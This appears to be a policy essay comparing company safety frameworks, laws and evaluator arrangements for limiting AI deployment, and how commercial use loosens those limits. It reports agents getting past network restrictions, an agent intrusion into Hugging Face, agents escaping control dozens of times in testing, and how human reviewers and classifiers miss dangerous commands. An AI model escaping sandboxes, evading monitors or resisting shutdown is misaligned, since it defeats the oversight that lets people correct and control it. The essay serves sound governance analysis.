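A developer would have less reason to rush a release if its rivals had to follow the same rules. So far, AI companies have written most of the rules restricting how they deploy models, while most laws only require them to explain what they are doing and report what goes wrong.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

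Most of these rules are about misuse, such as a novice getting help to make a known biological weapon. One cybersecurity rule bears directly on takeover. It requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level. Part of the reason is that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might bypass the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. The rule leaves room for interpretation. The July test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion involved tens of thousands of agents, but a company could call that an evaluation rather than a deployment.

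The framework is looser about self-improvement. A model at the High level helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. The only safeguard this category requires at that level is tighter security. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level in November, and nothing in the category limits how many copies of a model may help build the next one or what they can access while they do it.

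OpenAI's rule on halting development applies at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (about four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keep that up for several months. The second test would come late, because a developer that waited three months to confirm the faster pace would have built about three more generations in the meantime.

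OpenAI also lists abilities that it studies but does not yet track in the same way. One is autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and eWeek reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law, but the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document has a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

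Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until it has added enough safeguards. OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. To help with this, it sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk:

| Tier | Ability | Hiding from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
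| 2 | Roughly equal to a human expert on long tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

A tier 2 model is roughly at the concealment threshold. A tier 3 model could be close to the takeover threshold, and OpenAI's examples of its abilities include acquiring resources despite active countermeasures.

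The tiers have two weaknesses as a guide to takeover risk. OpenAI places models in tiers by evaluating them, but tier 2 models are those that can evade evaluations. The tiers are also based on a model's capabilities and not on its access or resources, so a model would stay in the same tier if OpenAI gave it administrator rights. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

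### Three stages from training to release

OpenAI published the most specific limits in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier training has no live internet access, and a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole computing cluster separate the model from the outside world.

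Any research task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These safety cases may not yet be very rigorous. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the kind of safety case used in aviation and nuclear power as an "aspirational north star".

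OpenAI enforces its decisions through a central system called Control Room. Before a model produces a response, the software running it checks with Control Room, which blocks the response if someone has stopped the task. Output ends within 35 seconds of the order to stop. An automated monitor can also give that order, and if Control Room breaks down, frontier models used for research stop too. OpenAI can therefore stop an experiment even if the researcher forgot to build in a shutdown switch.

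In the September training run, monitoring caught an agent getting past its network restrictions, but the run continued. If the monitor had stopped the run through Control Room, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

Detection would then cause most of the delay, and that delay matters more when more copies are running. OpenAI says it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A group of that size does 2,500 hours of work in 15 minutes, and about 97 hours in 35 seconds. OpenAI cites such large groups as a reason for strict controls during research, but it does not cap their size. Control Room could probably enforce a cap, since every task already needs its permission.

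The limits loosen considerably at the next stage. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk, and it relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring at this stage. Beforehand, it tests how the model behaves on replayed records of real coding work. OpenAI also expects staff who use its coding agent to run a tool that refers risky actions back to them.

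As with other staged rollouts, an AI above the concealment threshold could pass the tests and then receive the access that OpenAI withheld during training. The remaining protection would be OpenAI's monitoring, which covers everything its frontier models do at this stage.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause. The policy now centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with a procedure for their outside review. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary.

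Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses takeover-related risks at length. Anthropic argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own use of them. The internal measures it lists include sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, filters that block some actions, and a review before internal deployment begins.

Anthropic is more confident in some steps of this argument than in others. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that is present in all circumstances and that nobody has noticed. If a model did have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the chance that safeguards would then fail is 40%. The overall risk is at most 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment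 were 10%, that maximum would rise to 4%.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to tell whether its models are misaligned. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The outside review was fairly favourable. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

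Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. That version extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also began to address models that might resist being directed or shut down, though its approach was exploratory.

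Companies agree most on what to do in an extreme case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are ready.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must also consider many of the factors that deployment limits change, including the model's access to tools, computing power and critical infrastructure, how easily it can run in parallel, and how many people use it.

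The code sets no maximum for any of these. A company that finds the risk unacceptable has to act, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model. The code also suggests staged access as a safeguard. The company makes the first assessment, and the EU's AI Office can challenge it. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

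California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers internal use more directly. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also has to send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents. The law does not limit how many copies the developer may run or what those copies may access.

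SB 53 also lets the state fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks. This gives some legal force to promises that would otherwise be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI also keeps its document for regulators separate from the one describing practices that go beyond the law.

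New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours.

The United States has no general law of this kind. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for early government access to new models, but companies take part voluntarily. Ten days later, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and one other model. This was far more restrictive than anything in the order, but it applied only to those two models and set no conditions that other developers could follow in advance.

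On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares these instruments across the four kinds of deployment limit. A dash means that the instrument sets no specific limit of that kind.

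| Instrument | Parallel instances | Permissions and network access | Critical systems | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | – | Misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments at High cyber level | – | No release at High level until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | – | – | – | No deployment while risk is unacceptable |
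| OpenAI's three stages | – | No live internet in frontier training; approval for agents' research tasks | – | Safety review before each stage |
| Anthropic's policy and risk report | – | Sandboxes and filters in internal use | – | Review before internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | – | – | – | Safety case before release and some internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | A factor to assess | A factor to assess | A factor to assess | Restriction or withdrawal may follow if risk is unacceptable |
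| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | – | – | – | – |
| June 2026 executive order | – | – | – | Voluntary early access for government |
| White House accord | – | – | – | – |

None of these instruments caps how many copies of an AI can run at once. The EU code comes closest, but a company that has considered the risks can still run as many as it likes. The instruments also don't keep AI out of critical systems. Rules for particular sectors cover that, but most are advisory or not yet in force.

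The next table separates the instruments that limit deployment from those that only require information about it.

| Instrument | Main effect | What triggers it | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Limits | A model reaches High or Critical | No | OpenAI's advisory group and board committee |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Limits | Planned deployment of a covered model | Partly, through SB 53 | OpenAI, then regulators |
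| OpenAI's three stages | Limits | Training, or a move to the next stage | No | OpenAI's advisory group and board committee |
| Anthropic's policy and risk report | Mostly reporting | Dates and events set in the policy | No | Anthropic and outside reviewers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Limits | A model reaches a set capability level | No | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Both | A very capable model enters the EU market | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds | EU AI Office |
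| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reporting | Large developers with very large models | Yes; RAISE from 2027 | State officials |
| June 2026 executive order | Early access | A company agrees to take part | No | Federal government |
| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | A company signs | No | Outside auditors |

The most specific limits on deployment are voluntary, and the most clearly binding rules require only reporting. Still, a developer that has to describe its internal use to officials every three months may monitor that use more carefully, and officials who read the summaries may ask for more.

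Only a few of the limits in the first table are aimed at takeover: OpenAI's limits on training and its rule for models with High-level hacking ability, Anthropic's internal safeguards, and Google DeepMind's review of internal use. All of these depend on the company that wrote them. Some rules against misuse also make takeover harder. Strong security around a model's weights helps much more than filters on customers' requests, because it makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere as well as for criminals to steal it.

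### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check whether the voluntary limits work. Anthropic promised to give evaluators access like that of its employees, and in September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms:

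- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed.
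- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Apollo's work is the most relevant to takeover. If Apollo finds that a model's reasoning would not reveal an attempt to undermine OpenAI, the model may be above the concealment threshold, and OpenAI would have reason to tighten its permissions. Finding that models haven't attempted this in internal use would be weaker evidence, since a patient AI would not have tried yet.

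Critics say the access falls far short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. In this respect OpenAI gives its own models more access than it gives the people checking them, because the models can read Slack once staff start using them for ordinary work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

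The restrictions also cover publication. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal or a refusal to confirm information affects its conclusions.

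More basically, thezvi complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and wanted to analyse internal incidents. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and all three believe the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

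OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but it is considerably more than outsiders had before and includes unreleased models and training data. Whether it works as a check will depend on what evaluators can publish when they find something embarrassing to OpenAI.

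### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the agreements. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the state's allegations.

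The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, it is hard to judge how serious the incidents were. They would be extremely alarming if they all resembled the Hugging Face intrusion, but would mainly show that the barriers were poor if each involved an agent opening one forbidden web page.

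OpenAI says it has been open about the problem, citing its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its warnings to affected organisations. It objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which prohibit misleading customers and endangering the public. If the case succeeds, a company's safety promises could have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely and to pay for its violations. Such an order could place binding limits on internal testing, where the instruments in the table are weakest. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what safe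 testing means with little established practice to rely on.

### Proposals for binding limits

The heads of both companies now say they want common rules. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit AI self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. This would fill the largest gap in existing law, because a government could then stop a dangerous model before it helped build its successor.

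Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a different proposal from OpenAI, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improve. Before its models passed each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules.

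OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Even if these problems were solved, perplexity would be a poor guide to the takeover threshold because, like OpenAI's risk tiers, it doesn't account for how a company deploys a model.

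## How fast commercial deployment loosens the limits

AI companies mostly review a model's risks when they build or release it, but customers can loosen its limits at any time afterward. They can approve its actions automatically, let it work for longer and connect it to more of their systems. Each change can lower the takeover threshold.

### Approving actions automatically

The most detailed public evidence on permissions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use Claude agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that thousands of customers had built on Claude. It could not link these calls into sessions, and it relied on Claude to classify them.

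At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time. Someone who starts five sessions every working day would reach 750 sessions in 30 weeks. Part of the rise may be a selection effect, because people who dislike handing over control may stop using the tool before then.

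Claude's longest stretches of unattended work also got longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar claims. All of them profit when people use AI more, but if they are right, users could loosen limits considerably before any new model prompts a review.

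Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users watching for these problems might not notice an agent that did its assigned work well while also doing something else. People were also less involved in harder work, with some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which included searching for unknown security flaws.

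### Reviewers who stop reading

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. Instead of asking users to approve each action, this mode uses an automated classifier to let safe actions through and block risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were still reading some things, but many had apparently stopped reading requests for single actions.

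By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let Claude run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

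Suppose an AI's plan needs three dangerous commands, and a reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each. The reviewer would miss all three 86% of the time. A classifier that misses 11% of such commands would miss all three about once in 750 attempts if its mistakes were independent. If all three exploited the same blind spot, it could miss them as often as one time in nine.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, and its testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the difference is large, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them. For everyday mistakes, the change probably tightened the limits. Auto mode even suspends users' broadest rules while it is on.

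It is less clear whether the classifier would stop a misaligned AI. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. A classifier may also share faults with the model it checks. If Claude Code can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The user may be more alert by then, but this means that the most suspicious sessions return to the kind of reviewer who did badly in the test.

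### More firms and more live systems

Agents are also spreading to more companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question.

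These surveys count firms but don't show which systems the agents can access. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives partial evidence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Agents may need access to live systems to deploy software, but they can often fix code on a copy.

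Each instruction to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who knew the subject well got about twelve actions per instruction and novices got five, so the people best able to judge the work also had more of it to check per instruction. These figures probably understate unattended work, because Anthropic excluded sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's use.

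The table puts the measures on a common scale.

| Measure | Change | Period | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users with rules allowing shell commands | Up about 5 points | Five weeks | 4.3 |
| Claude Code sessions spent operating software | 14% to 21% | About six months | 1.2 |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% to 40% | One year | 1.1 |
| American firms using AI | 18% to 22% | Eight months | 0.5 |

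Individual users loosened their settings about four times as fast as large firms took up agents, though the comparison is rough because the groups differ. The gap is unsurprising, since changing a setting takes seconds and introducing agents across a company takes months. Anthropic lets administrators fix the setting for a whole organisation, so an operator of a critical system can avoid relying on each engineer's patience.

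### Use inside the AI companies

Internal use has grown much faster. According to Transformer, the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow this much again.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of autonomy, the average number of times its staff intervened in a Claude Code session. It fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been right to intervene less, but they would have done the same with a misaligned AI that worked as well.

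Outsiders have little chance of seeing whether these trends continue. California requires companies to report on internal use. The reports are private, and Transformer found that a single science adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews them. An earlier draft of the law would have made the reports public, but legislators removed that provision after companies fought it. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, though the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

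### A budget that buys more each year

If a developer limits copies by limiting spending, the cap loosens as agents get cheaper to run. Suppose a company allows a project $2,400 a day and an hour of agent work costs $10. The budget pays for 240 hours, or ten agents working around the clock. If the price falls tenfold in a year, the same budget pays for 100 agents, and after another such year it pays for 1,000. A direct cap of ten instances would not change with the price. To keep the dollar cap equally tight, the company would have to cut the budget by about 17% every month.

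People disagree about how fast AI work is getting cheaper, partly because they measure different prices. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and the price of a token from a model of given ability has fallen steeply. Sceptics reply that customers pay for finished tasks, and that newer agents use far more tokens on each one. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a task uses eight times as many tokens, the task costs 80% of what it did, and the same budget buys only a quarter more tasks.

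Task prices better reflect what customers get for their money, but token prices may matter more for takeover risk because tokens are closer to a measure of how much thinking the AIs can do. An agent that uses eight times as many tokens on a task might use some of them for something its user did not ask for.

### Private gains and shared risks

Users loosen limits partly because they get most of the benefit and bear little of the risk. Suppose a company can save $10,000 a year by giving an agent administrator access, and that doing so adds a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to everyone is $100,000 a year, ten times the saving. But the company can lose no more than it owns. If it is worth $100 million, its own expected loss is $10 a year, so granting access looks well worthwhile to the company.

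*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating tasks across the economy, which keeps falling, with the cost of checking the results, which falls much less because it depends on human time. It argues that once agents can do more than people can afford to check, it becomes profitable for each firm to use them unchecked, while the risk builds up for everyone.

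Suppose an agent does a task for $100 and a person checks it for $50. Skipping the check saves a third of the total cost. If the agent's price falls to $1 and the check still costs $50, skipping it saves 98%. A firm that checks everything would then pay $51 a task, while a rival that checks nothing pays $1.

The argument is theoretical, and it leaves out much of the caution that companies ordinarily take. A company whose agent deletes its customer records suffers immediately, so it has reason to limit what agents can do. Anthropic's classifier focuses on harms of this kind. But a company that has protected itself against expensive accidents may have no commercial reason to also guard against a takeover.

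Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms liable for the harm their unchecked agents cause. That should help with a $10 million accident, but much less with the $1 trillion disaster in the example, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and after a successful takeover there might be no court to sue in.

### Developers that watch their rivals

Developers that keep tight limits may also lose customers to those that do not. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Critics objected to the clause because it could let the least careful developer cause other companies to loosen their limits too.

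Investors add to the pressure to deploy quickly. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, AI companies' value depends on the continued spread of a technology that their own developers say could do worldwide harm. Anthropic warned in the filing that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

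In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Anthropic will need people to use its models far more than they do now, which gives it a reason to make wide use easy.

Competition can also push companies towards caution. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's pledge on outside evaluators shows both the appeal and the weakness of this idea. It matched Anthropic's promise, but researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI then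 granted much narrower access.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

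The argument for this condition is that a company without a lead would achieve little by stopping, because its rivals would carry on and the least careful of them might set the pace. In a later, fuller account of the company's reasoning, Amodei says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company has more influence over how others behave.

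The drawback of this condition is that Anthropic need not pause when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a "significant" lead meant six months, Anthropic would rarely have one.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He adds that Amodei admits a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the argument for staying ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that the company proposing a slower pace was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

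Anthropic still paused voluntarily after adopting its new policy, although Transformer had titled its article on the policy *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Besides its pauses in August, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No incident had forced the delay, according to Amodei, and the company had no significant lead that would have limited the competitive harm. But Anthropic could have carried on without breaking any promise.

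Outsiders also cannot confirm that a delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

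After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This addresses one of the more dangerous kinds of access, but the rule exempts work on alignment and security. A misaligned AI could do great harm by sabotaging that work, so for takeover risk the exemption may be in the wrong place. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

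### Evidence that limits can hold

Some developers have tightened their limits even though this delays their releases. OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. It now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The slowdown is hard to see from outside, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The releases might have come faster without the new requirements.

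OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies are not penalised. The pause shows that a company can resist competitive pressure for a while, but OpenAI's call for common standards suggests that it does not want to rely on acting alone.

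Customers' use of agents is still limited too. According to the Census figures, nearly four in five American firms were not using AI. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Most of those were probably as minor as sending an email to a customer.

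McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%, even as more large firms scaled up agents. Disappointing returns could slow adoption and leave more time to set limits. They could also lead managers to conclude that the limits are keeping them from making a profit. Anthropic already tells its business customers that people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.
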